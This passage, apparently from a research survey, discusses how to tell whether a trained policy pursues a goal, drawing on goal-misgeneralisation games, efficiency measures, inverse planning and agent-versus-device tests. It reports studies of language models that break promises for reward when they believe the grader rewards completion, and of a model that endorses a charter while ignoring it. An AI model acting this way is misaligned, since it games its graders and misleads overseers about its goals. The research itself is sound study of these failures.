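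The wall at the end was still a possible goal, so the researchers built levels with a wall that the character could pass through. In all 114 runs in which the policy reached the wall, it kept going. This is evidence against both the wall and the location at the end of the level as the goal. Moving as far right as possible fits the behaviour better, but that goal is awkward to define as a fixed set of target states. The training method also produces a second network, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides the policy's learning. The critic gave its highest estimates near the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. Training on the same reward had therefore produced a policy that moved right past the wall and a critic that valued being near it.

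The other experiments separate goals of different kinds. In one maze game, the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and the policy later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. In another, the policy learned to find a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. In the third game, the policy collected keys and earned a reward for each chest it opened with them. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the policy went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures, in the corner of the screen, of the keys it had collected.

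*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes such cases in general terms. Training is ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies throughout the training conditions. A lemma shows that training may produce a policy that pursues the unintended objective elsewhere, but it does not predict which objective the policy will pursue. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour substitutes that are simpler than the intended goal, or that provide more frequent feedback, as keys do when only chests give reward. This is plausible, but too imprecise to have predicted that the policy would choose colour over shape.

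At least in games, preventing a policy from learning a substitute for the intended goal has proved easier than predicting when it will. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the policy pursued it much more reliably in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for a policy to find them anywhere. The amount of variation needed differs between games. In the grid worlds of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, ordinary training worked only when enough levels distinguished the intended goal from its substitute, about 1% of them in one game and about 10% in two others. In a maze with the cheese usually in the corner, regret-based methods succeeded with 1%, while ordinary training needed 10%.

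Rewarded examples may not always be necessary. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a policy that trained with the coin at the end of the level, then kept learning without reward information in levels with the coin elsewhere. It generalised to pursuing the coin, but its designers still had to supply levels where getting the coin and reaching the end were separate goals.

### Language models

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, built a test similar to CoinRun for language models. Their models assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. A charter sets rules for who should get the work and never mentions cost, while the rival aim is to spend as little as possible. Before learning the task, one model was trained on many documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both were then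 trained on the same 8,192 examples, in which the charter's choice was always the cheapest option.

When the two aims later conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The same examples had produced opposite behaviour, depending on what each model had read before. But replacing 2% of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut the first model's rate of following the charter to 13%. Asking the model would not have revealed this change, because it still discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

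The effect also depended on the training method. In another model, reading about the charter raised the rate of following it by 34 percentage points when the model then learned from examples, but by only 8 when it learned by reinforcement without written reasoning. Most of these results come from a single training run per condition in one simple setting, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The reversal is more convincing because it appeared in models of several sizes and with different amounts of reading.

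Moving an object does not always show which of two goals a model has. As long as the grader that scores its answers in training rewards the intended behaviour, a language model that seeks reward behaves like one that aims to do what its developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) therefore changes what the model believes. The researchers trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task while the company's leadership valued honesty; in the other, these preferences were reversed. They avoided putting these claims in the prompt because a capable model might recognise a test and act accordingly.

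Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise. Højmark and colleagues used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. This is close to a devaluation test, since the task stays the same and only the believed value of an outcome changes. The later model's choices depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted, but we can't tell from this whether it wanted approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, because both motives would produce the same shift.

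### Choosing the environments

These experiments all worked because someone had already thought of the rival goal and built an environment to expose it. The generalisation factor leaves the choice of environments to the observer, and that choice can decide the result. Suppose a policy always runs to the right-hand end and hits a displaced coin by accident 30% of the time. If the coin is displaced in every level, the policy reaches the end in all of them and the coin in 30%. If the coin is displaced in only 2% of levels, the policy reaches it in 98.6% of all levels, and the two goals fit its behaviour almost equally well.

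An observer could instead judge each goal by the environment where the policy does worst at reaching it, much as regret-based training concentrates on the worst levels. The coin would then score 30% however rare the displaced coins were. But a single level that is too hard for the policy would give every goal a low score. The worst case also can't distinguish between goals if no environment in the set does. In the grid-world experiments, regret-based methods could not help when the game never generated a level that separated the goals, unless they could create one by editing existing levels.

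Including as many environments as possible in the set doesn't solve the problem, because no policy reaches its goal in all of them. A salmon, for example, can't find its stream from a mountainside. A new environment may also leave it unclear what the old goal requires. The designers who rewarded the policy for reaching a yellow line never said whether a red line or a yellow gem would be the better substitute. The observer has to decide this before calculating the factor for "the yellow line" in that maze, and the policy's choice of the gem is a mistake only if the red line is the better substitute.

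### Lost skill or a different goal

A policy that reaches the coin in 30% of new levels may be pursuing something else, or it may be pursuing the coin but be bad at reaching it. The generalisation factor for the coin is low either way. To help distinguish these cases, an observer can compare it with the factors for other goals. If the policy reaches the right-hand end in nearly every level, it has kept its skill. If it reaches nothing reliably, it may have lost its skill or never had a goal.

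Langosco and colleagues tested their formal version of this comparison on a 20-by-20 grid. They wrote rules to imitate several kinds of policy and calculated whether the resulting paths were more probable if the policy was pursuing some square on the grid or following a bare input-output rule. When a policy went to the old target's position after the target had moved, its path was several million times as probable if it was pursuing a goal as if it was following such a rule. When a policy wandered at random until it happened on a route it had memorised, the calculated probability that it was pursuing a goal was only about 7%. The method can therefore distinguish the two kinds of failure when they are this clear. But the list of possible goals included the right one, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that in large environments sensible starting probabilities for goals are hard to choose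 and the calculation quickly becomes impractical.

Another approach is to keep the difficulty constant. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal. It describes standard capability tests, followed by changes to a grid that leave the task equally hard. A mirror image of a maze is exactly as difficult as the original, so if performance drops, the agent must be relying on something other than a general ability to reach the exit, perhaps a bias towards one side.

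The distinction can stay unclear even when the policy writes out its reasoning. Some models that had read about the charter quoted its rules, used them to narrow down the crews, and then picked the cheapest anyway. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether these models had forgotten some of the rules or were ignoring them.

### Goals that vary with the environment

Okasha points out that a person whose first approach fails may switch goals or give up instead of trying another, so plasticity and persistence describe much human behaviour badly. Højmark and colleagues similarly allow that a language model might try to please users in ordinary conversation but think about graders in tasks that resemble its training. They therefore describe a model as reward-seeking only on a specified range of inputs.

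Shimi's definition allows a goal to have different target states in different environments. Suppose a policy reliably collects the coin in levels with a blue background and runs past it to the end in levels with a red one. "The coin when the background is blue, otherwise the end" is a legitimate goal, and the policy generalises to it perfectly. The red levels count against "the coin", except where the policy runs into the coin by accident. The generalisation factor therefore favours the combined goal, and it would favour more elaborate combinations if the policy's behaviour were more varied.

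Only the length of the description limits how many targets a combined goal can include. A rule that switches between two targets based on background colour takes few bits to describe, and most people would accept that a policy following it has two goals and a way of switching between them. Specifying a separate target for each of a thousand levels would take about as many bits as listing where the policy ends up. Somewhere between these cases, the combined goal stops explaining the policy's behaviour and merely records it. Neither generalisation nor simplicity alone determines where that happens.

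## Efficiency: telling pursuit of a goal from success at it

When a policy visits every square of a maze, the generalisation factor can't single out one square as the goal, but the policy's route is more informative. Suppose the policy starts in a corner of an open 10 by 10 grid and sweeps along one row and back along the next. It reaches the far end of its starting column after 99 steps, although that square is only 9 steps away. A policy with that square as its goal would have gone straight there.

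Directness is evidence of a goal because few routes are direct. On a grid with four possible moves, a policy that acts at random goes five squares straight ahead with probability (1/4)^5, or about one in a thousand, while a policy heading for something in that direction does so every time. Those five steps are strong evidence that the policy has a target, but weaker evidence of which target, because it would take the same steps whether the target was five squares ahead or eight.

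### Detours that need a reason

Even infants seem to use directness in this way. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) showed one-year-olds an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier and touched a large circle. A control group saw the same jump with no barrier in the way. Both groups watched until they lost interest. The researchers then removed the barrier and showed two scenes, one in which the small circle went straight to the large one and one in which it jumped as before. Infants tend to look longer at what they do not expect.

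Infants who had seen the barrier looked longer at the jump, even though they had already watched it many times. They seem to have expected the circle to take the direct route once nothing blocked it. The control group looked equally long at both scenes, so the jump was not simply more interesting to watch. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) reports that nine-month-olds can also work out what such a circle will do when the situation changes.

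In the control group, the small circle had reached the large circle every time, yet the infants showed no sign of expecting it to take the shorter route. Consistent success alone was apparently not enough for them to treat contact as its goal.

Gergely and colleagues concluded that infants can judge whether an action is rational, and that they take Dennett's intentional stance. Premack and Premack (1997), in *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal*, accept the data but think the results show only that infants attribute a goal. They argue that if something must be rational to have a goal, and being rational means taking the shortest path, then nothing can pursue a goal irrationally. For them, taking the shortest path is a sign of motor competence. They also point out that no theory predicts which detours infants would tolerate. A ball jumping a barrier to reach another ball might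 jump higher than it needs to, or turn two somersaults on the way over, and still be pursuing that goal.

This is a good objection to making directness part of the definition of a goal, but a weaker one to using directness as evidence of a goal. A somersaulting ball can be heading for its target, but the target is easier to infer when the ball takes the shortest path.

Adults make finer judgements, which a model based on planning can reproduce. In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), people watched a figure move around a simple space with three possible goals and a wall, which in some scenes had a gap, and rated how likely each goal was. For each goal, the model calculated how probable the path would be if the figure were trying to get there efficiently, with occasional mistakes. It then used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each goal given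 the path. For example, a goal becomes less likely if the figure walks past a gap that leads to it. The model's probabilities closely matched people's ratings. When people judged a path as it unfolded, versions of the model that let the figure change its goal on the way matched better than one with a single fixed goal.

In both studies, the observer could see the obstacles. But how direct a path is depends on which routes the actor knows about. If someone takes the long way round a field because they believe the gate is locked, the detour will seem pointless to anyone who can see that the gate is open.

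### The efficiency factor

Shimi's efficiency factor turns directness into a number. For each environment E and starting state s from which π reaches the goal, divide the number of steps that an optimal policy takes by the number that π takes. Average this ratio over those starting states, then over the environments:

eff(g) = average over E of [average over s of (optimal steps from s ÷ π's steps from s)].

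Both averages leave out every case in which π fails. The optimal policy is the one that earns the most reward when each step outside the target states gives −1 and the run ends on arrival. A policy that always takes the shortest route scores 1, and one that always takes twice as long scores 0.5. The sweeping policy, starting from its corner, scores 9/99, or about 0.09, when the goal is the far end of its column.

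The efficiency factor also helps with goals of the form "A or B", which generalisation handles badly. A policy that reliably fetches bananas also reliably achieves "fetch bananas or win at chess", so the looser goal generalises at least as well, ignoring the triviality correction. But if the environments include one where the policy could win at chess in a single move, looking for bananas there is an inefficient way to achieve the looser goal.

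Efficiency doesn't rule out places the policy passes on the way to its goal. A policy that runs to the right-hand end of a CoinRun level also reaches the middle by the shortest route, so its efficiency score is 1 for both goals. Starting the policy beyond the middle separates the two goals, but through the generalisation factor, because the policy then never reaches the middle.

The efficiency factor leaves out failures, so a policy that almost always fails can still get a perfect score. For example, a policy that reaches the target from only one of a thousand starting states, an adjacent square, has an efficiency of 1 if it gets there in one step. Improving a policy can even lower its efficiency. A policy that goes directly to the target from ten starting states and fails from ten others scores 1, but if it learns to reach the target from the other ten at half the optimal speed, its score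 drops to 0.75. The factor measures how directly a policy moves when it succeeds, so it means little without the generalisation factor.

The score can also exceed 1, although Shimi intended it to lie between 0 and 1. This happens because the optimal policy has to do well across all the environments and may be unable to distinguish them. Suppose the exit is five steps to the left in 60% of corridors and five steps to the right in the rest, and a policy can observe only its own square. The optimal policy goes left first. A policy that goes right first takes 15 steps where the optimal policy takes 5, and 5 where the optimal policy takes 15. Its ratio is 1/3 in 60% of corridors and 3 in the other 40%, so its average is 1.4, which is higher than the optimal policy's score of 1.

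Comparing each run with the shortest path in that corridor would keep the score below 1, but even the best possible policy would then score only 0.73. It would be penalised for lacking information about where the exit was, like the walker who wrongly believed the gate was locked.

### Losing while trying to win

Shimi's *Focus* (2020) distinguishes pursuing a goal from achieving it. Its main example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which consistently loses to the stronger AlphaZero but still plays to win. The strength of AlphaGo's opponent seems irrelevant to which goal it is pursuing.

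The efficiency factor can't show this, because if AlphaGo loses every game there are no successes to average. Shimi's earlier proposal, which he called focus, compares actions instead of results. It sets a reward of 1 in the target states and 0 elsewhere, and considers all the policies that reinforcement learning would produce from this reward, including half-trained ones. The smaller the distance between a policy and the nearest of these, the greater its focus on the goal. The distance could be, for instance, the share of states in which the two choose different actions. A weak player whose moves resemble those of a half-trained program could therefore be fully focused on winning.

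But training can start from any policy, so if zero training counts, every policy is in the collection and would be maximally focused on every goal. Shimi suggested requiring enough training to update the estimated value of every state. One commenter replied that a program that had visited every position in Go would be extremely capable, so the requirement would exclude the weak players that the measure was meant to include. If a single update could change the estimates for many states, as in a neural network, the requirement would hardly restrict anything. Shimi dropped the requirement and had no replacement.

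The choice of learning algorithm causes a similar problem. If every possible algorithm is allowed, any policy could qualify, because some algorithm outputs that policy whenever it receives the goal in question. If only a few are allowed, the result depends on which ones. For instance, a simple algorithm that learns a separate value for every state learns nothing about states it has not visited.

Another commenter found a problem with the distance itself. In a chain of 1,000 states, a policy can either move on to the next state or go back to the beginning. One policy is trained on a reward at state 500 and another on a reward at state 501. Each moves forward until it reaches its reward, and goes back from there and from every later state. The two policies differ only at state 500, where the first goes back and the second moves on. They choose the same action in 99.9% of states, so by this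 measure each is almost perfectly focused on the other's goal.

Shimi responded that behaviour might not be able to distinguish the two goals, but this concedes too much. The first policy never reaches state 501 unless it starts there, so its generalisation factor for that goal is close to zero. The example shows that counting actions is a poor way to compare policies, because a single action can decide whether a policy ever reaches its target. A good measure would have to give more weight to such actions.

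### Planners with a limited budget

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, allow for failure by modelling how it happens. They assume that the actor plans ahead but can examine only a limited number of future states. When it reaches this limit, it heads for the most promising state it has found and plans again from there. The limit varies randomly between rounds of planning. The search is also slightly random, but favours states that seem easy to reach and close to the goal.

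An observer can use this model to infer the actor's goal from its path. The observer starts with many guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. It extends a plan only when the actor moves beyond it, so it doesn't need to work out the best route to every goal in advance. Guesses that predict the path well gain weight, and the total weight on each goal is the probability the observer assigns to that goal.

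Most of the detailed tests use a maze with three coloured gems behind locked doors, where each key opens one door and then disappears. In one run, the actor uses its only key on the first door on the way to the blue gem, not realising that it needed to collect two other keys first, so it can no longer reach the gem. The efficiency factor would discard this run as a failure, but the run is good evidence that the actor's goal is the blue gem, because the mistake makes sense only for someone who wants it. The model infers this goal as the actor unlocks the door.

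Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed eight people ten paths through such mazes, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful, and asked them to judge the likely goal every six steps. The model's probabilities had a correlation of 0.89 with the average human judgement, compared with 0.51 for a baseline model in which the actor knows the best route but sometimes takes a wrong step. The two models differ most clearly when an actor turns back to fetch a key it had missed. Under the baseline, the turn can be a few wrong steps taken by chance that happen to undo earlier ones, so the wrong gem remains more probable. In the planning model, chance affects the planning but not the steps, so turning back is evidence of a new plan, and the right gem becomes more probable.

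The advantage in accuracy is less clear. On computer-generated paths through the gem maze, the planning model ranked the true goal first in 74% of cases after seeing a quarter of the path, compared with 44% for the strongest baseline. After three quarters of the path, the planning model was still at 74% and the baseline had reached 80%. But the researchers had unfairly helped that baseline by letting it concentrate its calculations on the states the actor was going to visit. Without this help, the baseline could not finish its calculations in a maze of that size and did no better than guessing among the three gems.

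The same planning model had generated the inefficient paths, which makes the task easier than it would be with a real actor. On 150 paths by five people, whose way of planning was unknown, the model identified the goal in 79% of cases in the gem maze and 73% in a game of spelling words with blocks. This suggests that the model doesn't need to match the actor's planning exactly. In all these tests, though, the observer started with a short list of goals that included the true one, and nobody has such a list for a newly trained policy.

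In a comment on *Focus*, Zhi-Xuan pointed out that the model also separates competence from effort. One planner may be good at telling which states are promising but search only briefly, while another may be bad at it and compensate by searching for longer. If their routes are equally inefficient, the efficiency factor would give them the same score, though most people would say the second planner is trying harder.

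### Choosing at random among good options

Some AI designs are deliberately inefficient. Jessica Taylor's quantiliser picks at random from the best few per cent of the available options instead of always choosing the best one. It needs a fraction q and a base distribution, such as a person's probability of choosing each option. As *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) defines it, the quantiliser takes the options with the highest expected utility until their combined probability under the base distribution reaches q. It then chooses among them in proportion to their base probabilities. If some options tie at the threshold, they share the remaining probability.

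Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans for running a paper clip factory, and the plan that makes the most paper clips involves seizing the world's steel. A maximiser will choose that plan. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 picks at random from the best hundred plans, so it has a 1% chance of choosing it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the appeal of quantilisers by comparing the options to a large heap of apples with one rotten one in it. An apple chosen at random is very likely to be safe, but selecting as hard as possible might turn up the rotten one.

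The three reviewers behind the five tests suggested that quantilisers may be a reason not to tie goal-directedness to efficiency. A quantiliser may achieve its goal almost every time while taking a less direct route than it could. On this view, an inefficient system can be just as goal-directed as an efficient one, and people associate efficiency with goal-directedness because extreme efficiency is dangerous.

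This seems only half right. With q = 1, a quantiliser follows the base distribution and pursues nothing, so it loses both efficiency and goal-directedness as q rises from near zero to one. Quantilisers are a better argument against demanding high efficiency than against considering efficiency at all. A low q is not necessary to reveal the goal. If a quantiliser with q = 0.1 makes three separate choices, all three will be in the best tenth for its goal, which would happen only one time in a thousand under the base distribution. But the observer loses precision. The hundred quickest delivery routes may include most of the hundred that use least fuel, so it may take many choices to tell which of the two goals the quantiliser pursues, while a maximiser's single best route might be enough.

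### How well language models use their abilities

How close a policy comes to optimal depends on its skill as well as on whether it pursues the goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model could see the whole grid and had to move to a marked square. The share of its moves that were optimal fell steadily as the grids became larger and had more walls. The instruction was the same on every grid, so the simplest explanation is that the larger ones were harder, not that the model pursued the goal less.

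The same experiments show how inefficient moves can point to what distracts a policy. When the model needed a key to open a door on its way, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. Another maze had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, and the model picked up the key 67% of the time. Its moves were optimal slightly more often than in the same maze without the key (76.0% against 74.3%), but it reached the goal less often (71.4% against 75.5%).

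Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to take skill out of the measure by comparing each model with what its own abilities would allow. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual score − random score) ÷ (attainable score − random score),

where the attainable score is what the model would get on average if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose that choosing blocks at random gives a tower of 15 cm, that the model's measuring skill should let it build one of 18 cm, and that it builds one of 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 2/3. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its poor measurements permit.

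The tasks involve three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, and repeated measurements help because each reading has a typical error of 10%. To find the attainable score, the researchers recorded the model's errors in a separate task, estimating the height of one block. They then simulated thousands of runs in which a builder with errors of that size picked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

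A second task gives the heights and asks for two towers as nearly equal as possible, which tests whether the model makes the effort to consider enough arrangements. A third asks the model to build the towers as well, while the environment replaces a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserts irrelevant text from Wikipedia. The last task combines all of this with measuring the heights.

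Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each combination of task and number of blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a tower without doing so, which was not the best one possible.

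Here, taking more steps is a sign of pursuing the goal harder, but the efficiency factor is based on the opposite assumption. With three blocks, a model that stacks two of them without measuring anything will build the tallest tower a third of the time. Its failures the rest of the time don't affect the efficiency factor, and its route would be scored as perfectly direct.

The scores seem to measure something other than ability. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given pair of towers, but did no better than other models when they also had to choose the arrangement, so their goal-directedness scores were lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes on that task and still scored close to 1. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and this order mostly held on a further test of how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling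 down. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

A model might also do worse on the larger task simply because the conversation is longer. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organise the work themselves, so length is not the whole explanation. The method also assumes that models try their best on the small tasks, which is harder to check. If a model is careless on those too, the researchers will underestimate its abilities and overestimate its goal-directedness.

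Newer models have superseded all eight, and the tasks may be too easy to test their successors well. Thomas Kwa, in a forum post titled *GDM paper*, noted that Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 scored above 95%, and that even GPT-4 scored above 70%. Everitt and colleagues also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often invented the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult. Harder tasks would help only if they divide neatly into parts, because otherwise researchers cannot calculate the attainable score.

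The measure also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short and finish promptly could have stopped measuring in pursuit of those goals. Its low score for building the tallest tower would then be a sign of a competing goal, and the same run might look highly goal-directed if it were scored for finishing quickly.

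## Explaining a policy by a goal or by a mechanism

A stone dropped from a roof reaches the ground every time, by the shortest route, and "get to the ground" is a very short description. This goal does well on simplicity, generalisation and efficiency, but the stone's fall can be explained without it. Those criteria compare a goal with the behaviour or with other goals, but not with explanations that involve no goal. Under the comparative criterion, an observer should ascribe a goal when it explains the behaviour better than a mechanical rule of similar length.

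*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) applies this idea to three of Dennett's examples, including a thrown stone and a thermostat. Newton's laws predict the stone's whole parabola, whereas a goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why the stone takes that path and not another. The thermostat is a borderline case because its rule and its goal are about equally simple.

The policy network in AlphaGo takes in a board position and outputs a move. It doesn't look ahead, so it is as purely reactive as the thermostat, but it still plays Go at a high level. A mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while the description "it wants to win at Go" is very short. By this criterion, a system can have a goal without planning.

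Fernandez's reply to the triviality result makes the same argument. A goal can be the better explanation because it saves effort, as well as because it gives a shorter program. Someone with a chess program's code could work out its next move by hand, but would usually do better to ask what they would play to win.

How much effort a goal saves depends on who is predicting, so this version is open to Shah's objection about the relatives who explain their laptops by goals. One participant in the discussion replied that the definition should also cover mice, which are not dangerous either, and that danger depends on how powerful an optimiser the best model describes. That is a fair answer about danger, but Shah also distinguishes two reasons for ascribing a goal. An observer may do so because they know too little to have a better model, even though the goal predicts poorly, or because the goal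 accurately predicts behaviour in new situations. The relatives have only the first reason. A useful comparison therefore needs a fixed set of mechanical rules to compare with the goals, and a check on how well the best explanation predicts.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues compare the two kinds of explanation using probabilities. They call a system a device when an observer describes it directly by its input-output rule, and an agent when the observer describes it by the function it optimises. The observer records the system's inputs and actions, then calculates how probable those actions would be under each kind of description. Langosco and colleagues later adapted this method for their 20-by-20 grid.

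On the device side there are many possible rules d, each with a weight w_d, and the weights add up to 1. The probability of the actions is the weighted average over all the rules:

M_d = sum over d of w_d × P(actions | inputs, d).

The goal-based explanation represents each possible goal as a utility function u. For every situation in the record, the observer works out which actions are best for u. An agent with error rate ε chooses at random among the best actions with probability 1 − ε, and at random among the other actions with probability ε.

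Since the observer doesn't know ε, the calculation averages over all values from 0 to 1, treating them as equally likely. Suppose the record has T steps, and the system took a best action in B of them. If every step has a single best action and there are A actions to choose from, the average is

P(actions | inputs, u) = 1/(T + 1) × 1/C(T, B) × (1/(A − 1))^(T − B),

where C(T, B) is the number of ways to choose B steps out of T. Averaging over the goals, with weights w_u, gives

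M_g = sum over u of w_u × P(actions | inputs, u).

Orseau and colleagues give agents and devices equal prior probabilities of one half. Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | actions) = M_g ÷ (M_g + M_d).

This formula has no separate term for the length of an explanation, but length still matters. A family of rules that could fit almost any behaviour must spread its probability over many behaviours, so it gives little to the one that occurred. −log₂ M_d is also the number of bits needed to record the actions with a code based on the device rules, and −log₂ M_g is the number needed with a code based on the goals.

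### Ten steps towards a balloon

In the paper's test world, a triangle moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four balloons. The possible goals are to reach the red, green, blue or magenta balloon, and each goal has a weight of 1/4. Suppose the triangle takes ten steps, and each is the only optimal action for reaching the magenta balloon.

With the error rate unknown, the first correct step has a probability of 1/2. That step makes a low error rate more likely, so the probability rises to 2/3 for the next correct step, then to 3/4, and so on up to 10/11. The product of these probabilities is 1/11. Multiplying it by the goal's weight gives 1/44, and the other three goals can only add to this, so M_g is at least 1/44.

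The device rules respond only to a context, which consists of the kind of cell in front of the triangle and the triangle's last move. In each context, a rule has some unknown probability of taking each of the four actions, and the calculation averages over all the possibilities. For a context that occurs n times, with the four actions taken n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄ times, the result is

3! × n₁! × n₂! × n₃! × n₄! ÷ (n + 3)!.

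If all ten steps are the same move in the same context, as they might be along an empty corridor, their probability under the device hypothesis is 3! × 10! ÷ 13!, or 6/1716. The first step has probability 1/4, and the probability of repeating it then rises with each step, from 2/5 to 3/6 and finally to 10/13. The probability that the triangle is an agent is then at least (1/44) ÷ (1/44 + 6/1716), or about 0.87.

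If the ten steps occur in ten different contexts, earlier steps don't help predict later ones under the device hypothesis. Each step then has a probability of 1/4, so M_d is (1/4)^10, or about one in a million. M_g has the same lower bound as before, so the odds are now at least 24,000 to 1 in favour of an agent. The agent is favoured because one goal covers all ten contexts, while a device needs a separate instruction for each. This is a precise reason to test a policy in varied surroundings.

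The evidence can still favour a goal when the policy makes a few mistakes. If two of the ten steps were wrong, M_g would be at least 1/17,820, and with ten different contexts the odds would still be at least 59 to 1 in favour of an agent.

Treating all error rates as equally likely means including rates above 3/4, at which the agent does worse than chance. As a result, if the triangle took twenty steps in twenty different contexts and never chose the best move towards the magenta balloon, that goal alone would make the odds almost 4 to 1 in favour of an agent. Something that steadily avoids a balloon may well be an agent, but the formula treats reaching the balloon as its goal.

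### Six paths

Orseau and colleagues steered the triangle themselves, so the paths did not come from a trained policy. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each path's probability, so lower numbers mean better predictions. A difference of 2.3 corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1.

| Path | Device | Agent | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 300 million to 1 for a device |
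| Turning whenever a wall is in front | 20.09 | 45.55 | 100 billion to 1 for a device |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 900 to 1 for an agent |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | 100,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Heading for one balloon, then changing course to the green one | 64.49 | 30.30 | 700 trillion to 1 for an agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for a device |

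The results mostly match intuition, but the odds indicate whether the triangle has a goal, not how strongly it pursues that goal. The route to the blue balloon has an efficiency of only 36/66, or about 0.55, yet it produces much higher odds than the direct route to the magenta one. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the detours. A long and complicated path provides more evidence that a goal is involved. Assessing how strongly a system pursues its goal therefore requires other measures.

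The result for the path along the walls depends on which goals are on the list. Orseau and colleagues note that the triangle may seem to want to avoid walls, but find that this impression fades once one has the simple rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". But avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals, so the odds of 100 billion to 1 show only that the rule predicts the path far better than any of the balloon goals does. If the list had included a goal about walls, the odds could have been much closer, as with the thermostat.

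Assumptions about how agents behave matter just as much. To calculate the agent's score on the path that changes course, Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t. When they required a single goal throughout, the agent's score was 92.14, and the odds became about a trillion to 1 for a device. The same path is therefore overwhelming evidence for either an agent or a device, depending on whether agents can change goals. Allowing such changes seems reasonable, since people change their goals. It also has little effect when the goal stays the same, lowering the probability of the path by a factor of at most 100 over 99 steps.

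On the random path, the method assigns a probability of 92% to the device explanation. But guessing each of the hundred moves with a probability of 1/4 would score 138.6, which is better than either explanation's score. The method favours the device explanation because the goal explanation is worse, much as the goal explanation is favoured for Shah's relatives because its only alternative is worse. An observer should therefore look at the raw scores as well as the final probability.

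### When devices can imitate agents

The device rules in the grid world are deliberately crude. A more general test would include every rule that a computer could follow. The standard way to weight these rules is Solomonoff's prior, which gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ). If any program describes the system's behaviour correctly, the device side will soon predict almost as well as that program.

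But one of these programs is a planner, which takes a goal as input, works out the best actions and outputs them. Any agent whose goal takes ℓ(u) bits to describe is therefore also a device of ℓ(u) + c bits, where c is the length of the planner. So M_g is at most 2^c times M_d, and the odds in favour of an agent can't exceed 2^c to 1, however long the observer watches.

This limit may be very high, since a planner that takes 500 bits would allow odds of up to 2^500 to 1. But c depends on the programming language and would be close to zero in a language with a built-in planning command. The odds for an agent could then barely rise above even, whatever the system did. AlphaGo's policy network also becomes a less clear example, because if running time doesn't matter, its short training code can replace the list of weights, as with AlphaZero.

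Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest making running time count by using a speed prior for devices. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a version that gives a sequence of outputs x the weight

S(x) = sum over programs p that output x of 2^(−length of p) ÷ (running time of p).

Under this prior, doubling a program's running time lowers its probability as much as making it one bit longer. A device that imitates an agent must do the agent's planning, so if the planning takes a trillion steps, the device is penalised as if it were about 40 bits longer. Devices that run quickly are penalised less and remain strong competitors. Filan and colleagues proved that when some program can produce a sequence efficiently, a predictor based on this prior makes a number of errors that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. Unlike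 Solomonoff's prior, this prior is computable, but computing it takes impractically long.

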